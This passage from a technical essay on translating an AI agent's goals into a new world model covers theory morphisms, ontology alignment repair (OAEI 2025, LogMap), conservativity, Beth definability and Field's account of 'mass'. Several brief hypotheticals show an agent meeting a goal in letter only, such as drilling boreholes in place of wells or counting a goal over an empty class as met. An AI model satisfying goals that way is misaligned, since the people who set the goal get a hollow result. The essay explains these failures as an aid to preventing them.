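A translation between logics can be even less informative. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) compares ways of describing systems that move between states. In one of its examples, a translation replaces every system with a single state whose only transition leads back to itself, and strips the sentences of all references to transitions. This translation meets all the conditions, "however trivial and artificial it may be". A utility function translated this way would give every system the same value.

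### Requiring the old axioms to remain true

One way to exclude bad translations is to use the old ontology's axioms about its terms. A *theory* is a signature together with a set of axioms. A signature morphism is a *theory morphism* if the translation of every old axiom follows from the new axioms.

Suppose the old theory includes the axiom that every diamond scratches glass. If a morphism maps "diamond" to "graphite" and leaves "scratches glass" unchanged, the translated axiom is that all graphite scratches glass. This doesn't follow from an accurate new theory, so the morphism fails the test.

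If a translation passes the test, the agent will also never have to apply its old utility function to a state that its old theory ruled out. This is because in any model that satisfies the new axioms, the translated old axioms are true, so the original axioms are true in the reduct.

The test can expose errors. In *Shapes of Alignments*, Kutz, Mossakowski and Codescu try to interpret a publications database in an OWL-style ontology. The database requires every paper in its authorship table to appear in its table of papers, where each paper has a journal. In the translation, however, an article can have an author without being in any journal. The claimed theory morphism is therefore not provable, but Kutz and colleagues note that it becomes provable if one restricts the class of articles using the link from journals to their articles.

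But many wrong morphisms pass this test. If a morphism maps "diamond" to "graphite" and "scratches glass" to "marks paper", the old axiom "all diamond scratches glass" becomes "all graphite marks paper", which is true. The meanings of both terms have changed together, as in Putnam's permutations. A wrong morphism can also pass because the old axioms are too weak. If the only axiom about diamonds were that they are solid, a morphism could map "diamond" to "ice" and still pass.

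Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou interpret a small ontology in a larger one about scientific publications, and their example allows two translations of the word "article". The small ontology's axiom about articles requires only that each has an author and a title. They translate "article" as "publication", which in the larger ontology also covers conference papers. But the larger ontology has its own term "article", for a narrower kind of publication that also has an author and a title, so translating "article" as "article" would satisfy the axiom too. An agent whose goal is to collect articles would collect conference papers under the first translation and could ignore them under the second.

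More axioms would exclude more of these alternatives but also make it more likely that no theory morphism exists, because a new theory often contradicts the old one. If the old theory has the axiom that atoms have no parts, and the new theory describes their nuclei, the obvious translation of "atom" makes that axiom false. Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou suggest handling such contradictions by integrating only parts of the original theories. The agent would then have to decide which axioms it can give up without losing what it meant by "atom".

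World models that compute their predictions may need a stricter test. *Formalizing Representation Theorems for a Logical Framework with Rewriting* (2025) studies theories that contain both ordinary axioms and rules for rewriting one expression as another. A theory morphism must then also ensure that if the old theory rewrites one expression as another, the new theory can convert between their translations.

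### Combining two ontologies

Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou translate both the old ontology and the new one into a third, the reference theory, rather than translating the old one directly into the new. A statement in the old ontology follows from facts in the new one if its translation follows from the reference theory and the translated facts. In their example, a database query for people who have written a paper with Ann Smith in a journal with an impact factor above 1 becomes a query about researchers, articles and journals in the reference theory.

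They acknowledge that their definition allows trivial solutions, such as a reference theory that contains both ontologies side by side with no connection between them. Kutz and colleagues object that the definition also allows arbitrary maps between sentences, including one that sends every sentence to "true". This objection applies to the general definition but not to the first-order construction described above, which translates the negation of a sentence as the negation of its translation. Kutz and colleagues also point out that a suitable reference theory may not exist, and prefer to build one from the two ontologies.

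In their example, the first ontology has the classes Woman, Person and Bank, and the second has Woman, Human and Bank. People specify a small *interface* with two symbols, Woman and Person, and a signature morphism from it to each ontology. One morphism sends Person to Person and the other sends it to Human. A *pushout* then combines the two ontologies, merging only the terms that the interface links. The result has four classes: Woman, Human Being, River Bank and Financial Bank. The two banks stay separate despite sharing a name. Matching them would be the kind of error that matching systems made in the Circular Economy track.

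A pushout is a special case of a *colimit*, which combines any network of ontologies connected by morphisms. Hets can compute colimits for several logics. It keeps the original names where possible and adds numbers to them where it can't.

The interface can only make two terms equal or keep them apart, so it can't make Woman in one ontology a subclass of Person in the other. Antoine Zimmermann and colleagues, who had proposed the method, solved this by adding a third ontology as a bridge. Kutz and colleagues consider the bridge too loosely connected to the original ontologies. They instead extend the originals with any definitions and subclass axioms the connection requires, then combine the extended versions.

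Two terms can have related meanings without either being a subclass of the other. For example, "window" could mean part of a building in one ontology and a kind of bulletproof glass in another. Kutz and colleagues keep the two kinds of object separate and link them with the relation "consists of". An agent might need something similar if its old ontology had diamonds as objects and its new one had diamond only as a material.

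The combined ontology gives an agent a common language, but not necessarily a value for every new state. In most standard logics, a model of the pushout is a pair of models, one from each ontology, that agree on the interface. A new state is therefore compatible with every old state that agrees with it on the shared terms. The agent can evaluate a goal about women or persons, because both terms are shared. But if its goal is about banks in the old sense, it cannot tell from a state of the new ontology whether it has succeeded.

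People also still have to choose the interface. In *The Institutional Approach*, Kent (2018) divides ontology integration into an alignment step, which he describes as human-oriented and creative, and an automatic step that works out the consequences.

### Terms with no counterpart

An ordinary signature morphism must map every symbol in the old vocabulary to one in the new. This is a problem when the new vocabulary has no suitable symbol, since an agent that has to translate "phlogiston" may give it a bad translation rather than leave it out. *3/2-Institutions* (Diaconescu, 2017) extends the theory to morphisms that can leave some symbols untranslated. Diaconescu developed it to model how people blend concepts and how programmers merge software changes, since both can involve dropping something.

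If a morphism is partial, only sentences whose symbols all have translations can be translated. A new model also no longer determines the truth of the untranslated symbols, so instead of one reduct it has a set, one for each way of interpreting those symbols. The satisfaction condition must hold for every translatable sentence and every reduct in the set.

This gives a natural way to value new states when part of a goal has no translation. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor adopts a model that still has a right end but no coin. The morphism translates "at the right end" and leaves "heads" untranslated. If a goal is worth 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise, its possible values are:

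| Old goal | New state: at the right end | New state: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At the right end | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| At the right end and heads | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The third goal has no translation as a sentence, but its value is still definite when the agent is not at the right end. An agent that discarded every untranslatable sentence would lose this information. Where the value is "0 or 1", the theory gives no probabilities, so the agent would need another rule, such as assuming the worst or asking someone.

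Diaconescu's definition also allows a new model to have no reducts, in which case the old utility function would have nothing to evaluate. This doesn't happen in most of his examples. A follow-up, *Generic partiality for 3/2-institutions* (2017), observes that many of these examples can be built from ordinary institutions in the same way, by stating explicitly where each morphism is defined.

With partial morphisms, translating in several steps may no longer give the same result as using one combined translation. Suppose an agent's first change of ontology merges its old terms "hot" and "energetic" into a single term, and its second change drops that term. If the agent translates a new state back one step at a time, "hot" and "energetic" both take their truth value from the merged term, so they always agree. If it uses the combined morphism, neither old term has a translation, so their truth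 values can differ. The goal "hot exactly when energetic" is therefore certain to be true by the first method but undetermined by the second. An agent that drops terms should record its intermediate ontologies, since a direct translation from the oldest to the newest can lose information that the separate steps preserve.

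## Translations that add no new claims to the old ontology

A theory morphism ensures that the old axioms remain true after translation, but the new theory may also imply translations of sentences that the old theory left open. If an agent translates these back into its old vocabulary, it will hold new beliefs about diamonds or persons. Some of these beliefs are discoveries, and others are side effects of a bad translation. A translation is *conservative* if it adds no such claims.

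### Two definitions of a conservative extension

Suppose a theory T′ extends a theory T with new symbols and axioms. By the first definition, T′ is conservative if it has no new theorems in the old vocabulary. In other words, for every sentence φ that uses only the symbols of T,

if φ follows from T′, then φ follows from T.

By the second definition, T′ is a conservative extension of T if one can expand every model of T into a model of T′ by interpreting the new symbols so that the new axioms hold, without changing the objects or the interpretation of the old symbols. *Heterogeneously Structured Ontologies* (Kutz, Lücke and Mossakowski, 2008) uses this definition and calls an extension *definitional* if there is exactly one way to expand each model. For example, adding a class defined as everything that is both an author and a reviewer is definitional. Adding a class Keynote without any axioms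 is conservative but not definitional, because any set of objects could be the keynotes.

The second definition implies the first. Suppose φ follows from T′, and take any model of T. Its expansion is a model of T′, so φ is true there. The expansion leaves the old symbols unchanged, so φ is also true in the original model. Since this holds for every model of T, φ follows from T.

The first definition does not imply the second, because the old language may be unable to express what the new ontology rules out. Suppose the old ontology has only the classes Author and Person, and its language can state only that one class is a subclass of another. The new ontology adds the classes Speaker and Listener, which must each have a member and cannot share any. It therefore requires at least two objects, which rules out an old model containing only Ann. But it implies no new subclass relation between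 Author and Person, so it is still conservative by the first definition.

In first-order logic, "there are at least two things" would be a new theorem. More generally, if the old vocabulary is finite, each finite model has a first-order sentence that describes it completely, up to the choice of objects. If the new theory excludes that model, the negation of its sentence is a new theorem. With infinitely many objects or a weaker language, an agent that checks only for new theorems could fail to notice that it has lost some of the states its utility function ranked.

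Even a conservative translation can be useless. Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou suggested requiring conservativity to rule out trivial translations, such as one that sends every sentence to "true". Kutz and colleagues reply that a translation could still send every theorem to "true" and every other sentence to "false". This is conservative, since the old theorems and no other sentences become theorems. But "every diamond is in the vault" is not a theorem, so it would become "false", and the agent could never achieve its goal.

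### Weaker tests for ontology alignments

An ideal test of an ontology alignment would merge the two ontologies, add the correspondences as axioms, and list every new consequence in the vocabulary of either ontology. Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini point out in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings* that no algorithm can produce this list for expressive description logics, and that the list can be infinite. They therefore compare only the subclass relations between named classes before and after the merger.

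A merged ontology is *inconsistent* if it has no models, and *incoherent* if its axioms force some class to be empty. An incoherent ontology can still have models, but that class is empty in all of them. In ontology matching, the *consistency principle* requires that the correspondences not force any class to be empty, so "coherence" would be a more accurate name. The *conservativity principle* requires that the correspondences create no new subclass relation between two classes of the same ontology.

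Solimando and colleagues take an example from Optique, an EU project on access to industrial data. It had one ontology derived from an oil company's database and another, based on data published by the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, whose terms people used to write queries. In the second ontology, exploration wells are a kind of well and exploration boreholes are a kind of borehole. A matching system returned these two correspondences, among others:

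| First ontology | Relation | Second ontology | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplorationWellBore | narrower than | Exploration_well | 0.6 |
| ExplorationWellBore | equal to | Explor_borehole | 0.8 |

Both look plausible, but together they imply that every exploration borehole is an exploration well, which neither ontology implies by itself. A search for wells would then also return boreholes. The error would matter more in a goal. If a well can have several boreholes, an agent whose goal was to drill ten exploration wells could drill ten boreholes in one well and count the task as done.

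### What the 2025 audit found

OAEI applies both principles in its Conference track, where systems match seven ontologies in all 21 pairs. The table gives the 2025 results from Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues. The last two columns show total violations across all pairs.

| System | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Incoherent alignments | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
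| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 7 | 107 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 9 | 115 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 8 | 136 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 3 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 3 | 18 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The F-measure is a poor guide to these violations, even though the organisers scored the systems against a reference alignment from which they had removed all known violations of both principles. ALIN and LogMap have nearly the same F-measure, but a third of ALIN's alignments force some class to be empty and none of LogMap's do.

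LSMatch has the fewest violations, but it also has the lowest recall and doesn't match properties. An empty alignment would have no violations. Low recall isn't enough to prevent violations, since LogMapLt, a lightweight version of LogMap, also has low recall but has 97 conservativity violations.

Session and Rejected_Paper, from an ontology called ekaw, were among the classes that most often became empty. Any claim about all members of an empty class is true. An agent whose goal was to notify the author of every rejected paper would therefore consider the goal achieved without notifying anyone.

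Some of the most frequent conservativity violations are absurd, such as the claim that every record of attendance is a city. Another frequent violation is the claim that every PowerPoint presentation is a document, which is true. OAEI warns that violations can be false positives, because the merged ontology may imply something correct that the original ontology didn't state.

In the Anatomy track, only four of the 11 systems produced coherent alignments, and all four were versions of LogMap. Matcha had the best F-measure, but its alignment was not coherent. LogMap-Bio, one of the four, had the second-highest recall, so a coherent alignment need not miss many pairs.

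### How LogMap finds and removes conflicts

LogMap's repair method turns the subclass axioms and correspondences into if-then rules, such as "if something is an exploration well, it is a well". If two classes are disjoint, the rule is that belonging to both implies a contradiction. LogMap then takes each class in turn, assumes it has a member, and applies the rules until nothing new follows. If it reaches a contradiction, the class must be empty. LogMap records which correspondences it used and removes one or more of them, preferably those with low confidence. Each check takes time at most proportional to the size of the rule set, so the method works even for very large ontologies.

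This procedure finds nothing wrong with the boreholes at first, because no class is empty. Solimando and colleagues expose the error by adding disjointness rules. Their method treats two classes in an ontology as disjoint if neither is a subclass of the other and they share no subclass, as is the case for wells and boreholes. By the first correspondence, an exploration wellbore is an exploration well, and so a well. By the second, it is an exploration borehole, and so a borehole. Because this is a contradiction, the method removes the correspondence with confidence 0.6 and keeps the one with 0.8.

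The extra rules don't catch every new subclass relation. In the first ontology, every operator is a company. The second ontology makes every company a field operator, presumably because it was written with only oil companies in mind. The correspondences equate the two Company classes and make field operators a kind of operator, so the merged ontology implies that every company is an operator. Because the first ontology already makes operators a subclass of companies, the method can't treat the two classes as disjoint and doesn't count the new relation as a violation. Solimando and colleagues acknowledge that counting it would be reasonable.

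They tested the method mainly on reference alignments that people had compiled or checked by hand. The table shows some results for the faster of the method's two versions, which adds disjointness rules only where it has found a violation. Each equality counts as two correspondences, one in each direction.

| Ontologies | Correspondences | Violations before | Correspondences removed | Violations after |
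|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optique (oil and gas) | 102 | 214 | 41 (40%) | 0 |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 3,032 | 1,321 | 491 (16%) | 0 |
| Two social science thesauri | 6,322 | 42,045 | 3,058 (48%) | 0 |
| FMA and NCI (medicine) | 5,821 | 19,740 | 2,175 (37%) | 103 |
| FMA and SNOMED (medicine) | 17,212 | 125,232 | 8,342 (48%) | 0 |

There can be far more violations than correspondences because subclasses inherit violations. If a correspondence wrongly makes one class a subclass of another, all subclasses of the first also become subclasses of the second. Some violations remain because the if-then rules capture only part of the ontologies' content.

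The method can discard many accepted correspondences. On the anatomy ontologies, it removed 491 one-way correspondences from an alignment that OAEI treats as correct. Each equality consists of two one-way correspondences, so between 246 and 491 of the 1,516 equalities would be lost, depending on how many of the removed correspondences belonged to the same equality. Solimando and colleagues call the repairs "rather aggressive" but prefer them for Optique, on the principle of "better safe than sorry".

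### The dispute over repair

A violation shows that the correspondences and the ontologies don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong. In the Optique example, the first ontology lists appraisal wellbores and exploration wellbores as separate kinds of wellbore. In the second, appraisal boreholes are a kind of exploration borehole. If each wellbore class is equal to the matching borehole class, appraisal wellbores must be a kind of exploration wellbore. Solimando and colleagues count this as a violation, but it may be a fact that the first ontology leaves out. Removing the violation without changing the ontologies requires weakening or deleting a correspondence that looks correct.

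Ivanova and Lambrix therefore take the opposite approach, as Solimando and colleagues report. They treat such violations as false positives and add the missing subclass relations to the original ontologies instead of removing correspondences. Others have also suggested that fixing the ontologies may be better. Solimando and colleagues decided against this for Optique because the petroleum community had already agreed on the content of one ontology and the other was directly linked to the database.

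Both approaches seem right in some cases. Adding the missing relation is better for the appraisal wellbores, but it would be a mistake for the boreholes because it would make the false claim permanent. For the companies, it may be best to correct the second ontology's axiom or to stop treating its "company" as the ordinary term. Someone who knows the oil industry could easily tell these cases apart, but the disjointness rules treat the first two the same way and don't detect the third.

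A method that removes correspondences needs a way to choose between them. *Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics* (Santos, Faria and colleagues, 2015) reports that alignments of large ontologies are often incoherent, and it uses confidence to help choose which correspondences to remove. But confidence can be misleading. In the Circular Economy track, all of Matcha's most confident matches were wrong. Confidence can also be uninformative, as in the 2025 Conference track, where five of the seven systems gave every correspondence a confidence of 1. If confidence values are missing or unreliable, LogMap can compute new ones from how similar the neighbourhoods of the two terms are. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* uses a language model's judgement as another source of evidence.

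The dispute also affects how OAEI scores systems. If the organisers repair a reference alignment, a system loses precision for finding a removed correspondence, even a correct one. If they don't, a system that avoids violations loses recall. For a 2026 track on defence and security ontologies, OAEI publishes both the original and repaired alignments and uses the repaired one for the main results.

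Removing correspondences is less clearly the safe choice for an agent. In Optique, a missing correspondence may make a query miss some data. If an agent has to protect every person, and a repair removes the correspondence for one kind of person, the agent may stop protecting them. A false correspondence could also be harmful, for example if it made the agent protect statues instead of people. So which error is safer depends on the goal, and the repair methods don't take the goal into account.

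### Should the translation of a goal be conservative?

If the translation had to be fully conservative over the old theory, an agent could hardly learn anything about the things it cares about. Suppose the diamond maximizer's old theory doesn't cover what happens to diamonds in very hot air, and its new theory implies that they burn. The obvious translation isn't conservative, because it adds this new claim about diamonds. To make it conservative, the agent would have to reject the discovery or translate "diamond" as something else. The agent would do much better to accept the discovery and keep its diamonds away from very hot air.

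The utility function doesn't need full conservativity either. The agent can still describe new states in the old vocabulary even if some old states no longer correspond to any new state. For example, the old theory allowed a state in which diamonds lie intact in a furnace. The new theory excludes that state, so the agent never uses the utility it had assigned to it, and the ranking of the remaining states doesn't change. If the agent's favourite state turns out to be impossible, it can aim for the highest-ranked state that is still possible.

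The agent should avoid new claims that come from the translation instead of from evidence. Some are easy to identify, such as the claim that every exploration borehole is an exploration well, which uses only terms from the second ontology. Suppose this ontology is the agent's new world model and already includes everything the agent has learned. If a claim in its vocabulary follows only after the agent adds the old ontology and the correspondences, the agent has no new evidence for it. A better requirement is therefore that the old terms and axioms, once translated, add no claims in the *new* vocabulary. In other words, the combined theory should be conservative over the new theory, but not necessarily over the old one.

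If a translation defines every old term in the new vocabulary, it meets this requirement exactly when it is a theory morphism. The definitions add no claims in the new vocabulary, because they only introduce names. The old axioms add claims only if their translations don't already follow from the new theory. The requirement rules out the earlier translation of "diamond" as "graphite", which implied that all graphite scratches glass. The axiom that atoms have no parts also fails the test, but in this case the agent should give up the axiom and keep the translation. The test detects a conflict but doesn't show how to resolve it, as with ontology alignments.

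Other claims from the translation pass this test because they concern only the old terms. Suppose the diamond maximizer is considering two definitions of carbon, one based only on protons and one that also requires six neutrons. Both add nothing to the new theory's claims about nuclei, but they lead to different claims about carbon:

| New claim in the old vocabulary | Carbon has six protons | Carbon has six protons and six neutrons |
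|---|---|---|
| Diamond burns in hot enough air | follows | follows |
| All carbon atoms have the same mass | doesn't follow | follows |
| No carbon is radioactive | doesn't follow | follows |

The first claim follows under both definitions, so the agent can treat it as a discovery about diamonds. The other two depend on whether carbon-13 and carbon-14 count as carbon. More experiments on nuclei would not settle that, because both definitions are consistent with the same facts about nuclei. The agent needs to find out what the people who gave it the goal meant, or would want now that they know about isotopes.

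This comparison is only as good as the list of candidate translations. If every candidate equated wells with boreholes, the resulting claims would look like discoveries. The comparison also doesn't protect the agent from errors in the new theory, which are ordinary scientific mistakes and need more evidence to correct.

An agent can use these tests without automatically repairing anything. Solimando and colleagues recommend that software agents that use ontology matching to exchange plans not perform highly critical tasks if they detect conservativity violations. An agent translating its own goal could follow a similar rule, but it would first need to set aside new claims that come from evidence, or it would have to stop every time it learned something about diamonds.

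## Whether an old term can be defined in the new vocabulary

The diamond maximizer could compare two definitions of carbon because someone had already written them down. An agent with no candidates would first want to know whether a definition exists. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that, in first-order logic, a definition exists exactly when the facts stated in the new vocabulary determine what the old term applies to.

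### Implicit and explicit definitions

Suppose the agent combines its new theory with *bridging axioms*, which connect old terms to new ones. An old term is *implicitly definable* if any two models of the combined theory that have the same objects and agree on all the new terms also agree on the old one. It is *explicitly definable* if the combined theory implies that it is equivalent to some expression containing only new terms. An explicit definition settles what the term applies to, so every explicitly definable term is also implicitly definable. Beth's theorem is the converse, that every implicitly definable term is also explicitly definable.

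Ten Cate, Franconi and Seylan (2013), in *Beth Definability in Expressive Description Logics*, give an example with these axioms:

- Parents are exactly the things that have a child.
- Parents are exactly the fathers and the mothers.
- Every father is a man.
- Every mother is a woman.
- No man is a woman.

Let the new vocabulary contain only "woman" and "has a child". A woman with a child is a parent, so she is a father or a mother. She can't be a father, because fathers are men and no man is a woman, so she is a mother. Conversely, every mother is a woman and a parent, so she has a child. The new terms therefore settle who is a mother, and the definition is

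Mother ≡ Woman ⊓ ∃hasChild.⊤,

where ⊓ means "and" and ⊤ stands for everything. Without the last axiom, there would be no definition. If Ann is a woman with a child, one model could make her a mother, and another could make her a father and a man as well as a woman. The two models would agree on both new terms but disagree on "mother".

An ordinary reasoning program can test for implicit definability. It copies the theory and, in the copy, renames every term outside the new vocabulary, so that Mother becomes Mother′. Mother is implicitly definable exactly when the two versions together imply that Mother and Mother′ are equivalent. William Craig proved that if one formula implies another, there is a third formula that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. Mother implies Mother′, and the two versions share only the new vocabulary, so the third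 formula defines Mother in new terms.

For a goal, the agent can replace the old term with its definition whenever the new theory and the bridging axioms settle what the term applies to. If they don't, a longer search for a definition won't help. For instance, if the bridging axioms don't settle whether carbon-14 is carbon, two models can have the same nuclei but differ in which ones count as carbon. The agent then needs another axiom, such as one stating that the number of neutrons doesn't affect whether an atom is carbon.

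Errors in the bridging axioms also carry over into the definition. Suppose one axiom, written before anyone knew of fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), implies that every solid of pure carbon is either diamond or graphite. If graphite always forms flat layers and diamond never does, diamond can be defined as any solid of pure carbon without flat layers. An agent using this definition could meet a goal of making diamond by making fullerenes instead.

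### Definitions that are too long or don't exist

A definition can exist but be too long to write out. Ten Cate and colleagues prove this for ALC, a basic description logic, using a small theory that describes a counter. The theory has n yes-or-no properties, which serve as the counter's binary digits, and two relations, R and S. Each step along R or S lowers the counter by one, and an object has no further steps exactly when its counter is at 0. The relations therefore determine an object's counter value, which is the number of steps remaining.

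To define "the counter shows 3" using only R and S, one has to write "there is an R-step to something whose counter shows 2, or an S-step to something whose counter shows 2", and then replace both mentions of 2 with their definition. The length roughly doubles with every step. The highest value is 2ⁿ − 1, and its shortest definition in ALC has at least

2^(2ⁿ − 1)

symbols. This is 128 for n = 3 and more than two billion for n = 5. A richer language can help. If the language could treat "R or S" as a single relation, the definition would grow only exponentially with n. For theories written in first-order logic, however, no computable function limits how complicated the definitions can get.

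An agent may not need to write the definition out. It could keep the old term and the bridging axioms, and use a reasoning program to work out whether the term applies in each case. But people who wanted to check the agent's goal by reading it would then have no written definition of the term in the new vocabulary.

In some description logics, a term can be implicitly definable without having an explicit definition. This happens in ALC once one adds *role hierarchies*, which make one relation a special case of another. In an example from ten Cate and colleagues, a proud owner of something both owns and loves it, and further axioms ensure that anyone who isn't the proud owner of a car owns nothing that he or she loves. The proud car owners are therefore exactly the people who own something they love, so the owning and loving relations determine who they are. But the logic can't express this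 condition, because it can express that Ann owns something and that Ann loves something, but not that these are the same thing.

(Two of the three had earlier published a claim that such logics do have Beth's property, which the 2013 paper corrects.)

*Living Without Beth and Craig* notes that the property fails in description logics with role inclusions or nominals (classes that contain one named individual). OWL has both features, so an agent that uses it can't conclude that a definition exists just because the facts determine what the term applies to. The agent may still find a definition in a more expressive logic. A weaker property, which restricts the classes a definition may use but not the relations, holds more widely. Lyon and Karge (2024), in *Constructive Interpolation and Concept-Based Beth Definability for Description Logics via Sequents*, give a constructive method for proving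 this weaker property in many description logics.

Beth's theorem also fails when restricted to finite models. Suppose the old term "odd" applies to the leftmost cell of a corridor, and exactly one of any two neighbouring cells is odd. In a finite corridor, the left-to-right order settles which cells are odd, but no single first-order formula about the order defines "odd" for corridors of every length. If the agent knows the length, it can list the odd cells. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure occurs in some description logics, and they give an example of a term that has no definition even in full first-order logic.

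### Interpretation and equivalence

One can also compare two theories without bridging axioms. A *relative interpretation* of an old theory in a new one is a translation by formulas, like the earlier one for "carbon", that turns every old axiom into a theorem of the new theory. Every old theorem then also becomes a theorem of the new theory, so the old theory is consistent if the new one is.

As with theory morphisms, the terms can still change meaning. For example, mathematicians interpret hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through the same point, in ordinary Euclidean geometry. "Point" becomes "point inside a certain disc", and "line" becomes "diameter of the disc, or circular arc that meets its edge at right angles". All the theorems remain true under this translation, but an agent whose goal was to draw straight lines would now mostly draw arcs.

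*Definitional equivalence* is much stricter. Two theories with separate vocabularies are definitionally equivalent if one can add definitions of the second theory's terms to the first, and definitions of the first theory's terms to the second, so that the two enlarged theories have exactly the same consequences. A theory of the relation "before or at the same place as" and a theory of "strictly before" are a simple example. If ≤ is a partial order, the definitions are:

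x < y if and only if x ≤ y and x ≠ y,

x ≤ y if and only if x < y or x = y.

Translating ≤ into < and back gives the original relation. Having interpretations in both directions doesn't guarantee this, because translating a model there and back can produce a different model.

| Relation between the theories | What it keeps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit definition under bridging axioms | What the old term applies to, in every model of the combined theory | The bridging axioms may be false |
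| Relative interpretation | The old theorems | The terms may change meaning, and some old models may have no new counterpart |
| Definitional equivalence | The objects, and a one-to-one match between models | The terms may change meaning |

If the old and new theories were definitionally equivalent, an agent could translate its utility function into the new theory and back without loss. Scientific discoveries rarely allow this, because the new theory usually makes distinctions that the old one lacked. For example, two states that differ only in their isotopes correspond to a single state in the diamond maximizer's old theory.

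### Newtonian mass

The new theory can also offer two good candidates for one old term. The standard example comes from Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In special relativity, no quantity satisfies both claims. A body with rest mass m₀ and speed v has the relativistic mass

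m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Its momentum is m times its velocity, so relativistic mass satisfies the first claim. But m depends on how fast the body moves relative to the observer. Rest mass is the same for every observer but doesn't satisfy the first claim.

Field argues that nothing about how the Newtonians used "mass" determines which of the two they meant. Many of their statements about mass are true on either reading, so it would also be wrong to conclude that they were talking about nothing. He therefore proposes that "mass" *partially denoted* both quantities. A statement containing the term is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his claim is less sweeping than Putnam's. Field finds indeterminacy only in some cases, whereas Putnam's argument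 applies to every term.

Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise mass, and it starts with a 1 kg ball at rest. It can either add a second ball of 0.1 kg or accelerate the first to 60% of the speed of light.

| Action | Total rest mass | Total relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Add the second ball | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Accelerate the first ball | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |

"Adding the ball increases the mass" is true on both readings, so the agent can safely prefer adding the ball to doing nothing. "Accelerating the ball increases the mass" is neither true nor false. Which of the two actions is better also depends on the reading, so Field's account doesn't rank them. The problem would rarely arise at ordinary speeds. A 1 kg ball moving at 300 metres per second has a relativistic mass only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ kg greater than its rest mass, so Newtonian physicists had no reason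 from their measurements to distinguish the two.

Each definition leaves something to decide. Relativistic mass depends on the observer, so an agent that measured it in its own frame of reference could make everything it left behind 25% more massive by flying away at 60% of the speed of light. Rest mass doesn't add up the way Newtonian mass did. If two 1 kg balls fly apart, each at that speed, their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the rest mass of the pair as a system is 2.5 kg. A designer who chose rest mass would still have to choose between these totals.

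One could reply to Field that rest mass is the better candidate. In relativity, a four-dimensional version of momentum equals rest mass times a four-dimensional version of velocity. Rest mass therefore satisfies the second Newtonian claim and a close version of the first, and physicists today usually mean rest mass when they say "mass". This is a reasonable argument for choosing rest mass now, but it is less convincing as an account of what the Newtonians meant, because they had no concept of four-dimensional velocity.

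Thomas Kuhn took a more radical view in a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*. He held that Einsteinian concepts refer to different things than the Newtonian concepts with the same names, since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. If so, "mass" in the old goal has no exact translation. But the agent would still have to act, and both of Field's candidates would be closer to the old goal than most alternatives.

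Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, because nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. He argues that this imprecision is normally harmless because it doesn't usually leave a term's reference indeterminate. An agent that asked for guidance only when the candidate definitions favoured different actions, much as Armstrong suggests for splintering, would rarely have to ask about mass unless it could move things at enormous speeds.

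### Terms for things that don't exist

Other old terms refer to nothing. Before the mid-nineteenth century, many physicists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. They believed that it flowed from hotter to colder bodies, that adding it to a body made the body warmer, and that no process created or destroyed it. Nothing has all three properties. Rubbing two pieces of metal together, for instance, can produce heat for as long as the rubbing continues.

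David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives a general method for defining a theory's new terms using terms people already understand. One writes down everything the theory claims and replaces each new term with a blank. The terms then refer to whatever fills the blanks and makes the claims true. If the goal to be translated mentioned caloric, that word would become the blank, and words such as "hotter" and "flows" would keep their meaning. If nothing fits exactly, Lewis lets the term refer to whatever comes closest to making the theory true, provided it comes close enough.

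At least two modern quantities nearly match caloric. Internal energy flows from hotter to colder bodies, and adding it usually makes a body warmer, but friction can increase it by converting motion into heat. Entropy also flows with heat and is conserved in ideal reversible processes, but friction creates it.

Suppose an agent has to maximise the caloric in a sealed, insulated box, where a partition separates gas in one half from a vacuum in the other. If the agent opens the partition, the internal energy stays the same, but the entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin for each mole of an ideal gas. The agent would therefore have a reason to open the partition if caloric were entropy, but not if it were internal energy. To choose the closer fit, the agent would have to decide how much each of the old theory's claims about caloric matters. If its owner just wanted a warm room, the claim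 about warmth should probably count for more than the claim about conservation.

A looser standard for near fits lets more goals survive but makes bad translations more likely. A similar trade-off arises for causal theories of reference, on which a term refers to whatever caused the effects it was introduced to explain. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that critics accuse causal theories of making reference too easy, so that they can't account for terms that fail to refer. On a crude version, "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen, because oxygen is involved when things burn. Theories based on descriptions have the opposite problem, since they struggle to explain how a term can keep its referent when the scientific theory that uses it changes. Hao defends a combination of the two that identifies the referent by its causal role under specified experimental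 conditions.

A goal can be translated even if one of its terms refers to nothing, as in the earlier example where keeping phlogiston in a metal became keeping oxygen out. This translates the whole phrase but not the word "phlogiston", so it wouldn't help with the goal of filling a jar with phlogiston. If an agent treated the term as applying to nothing, every action would score zero on that goal, and the goal of having no phlogiston in the room would count as achieved from the start.

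### Can machines find the definitions?

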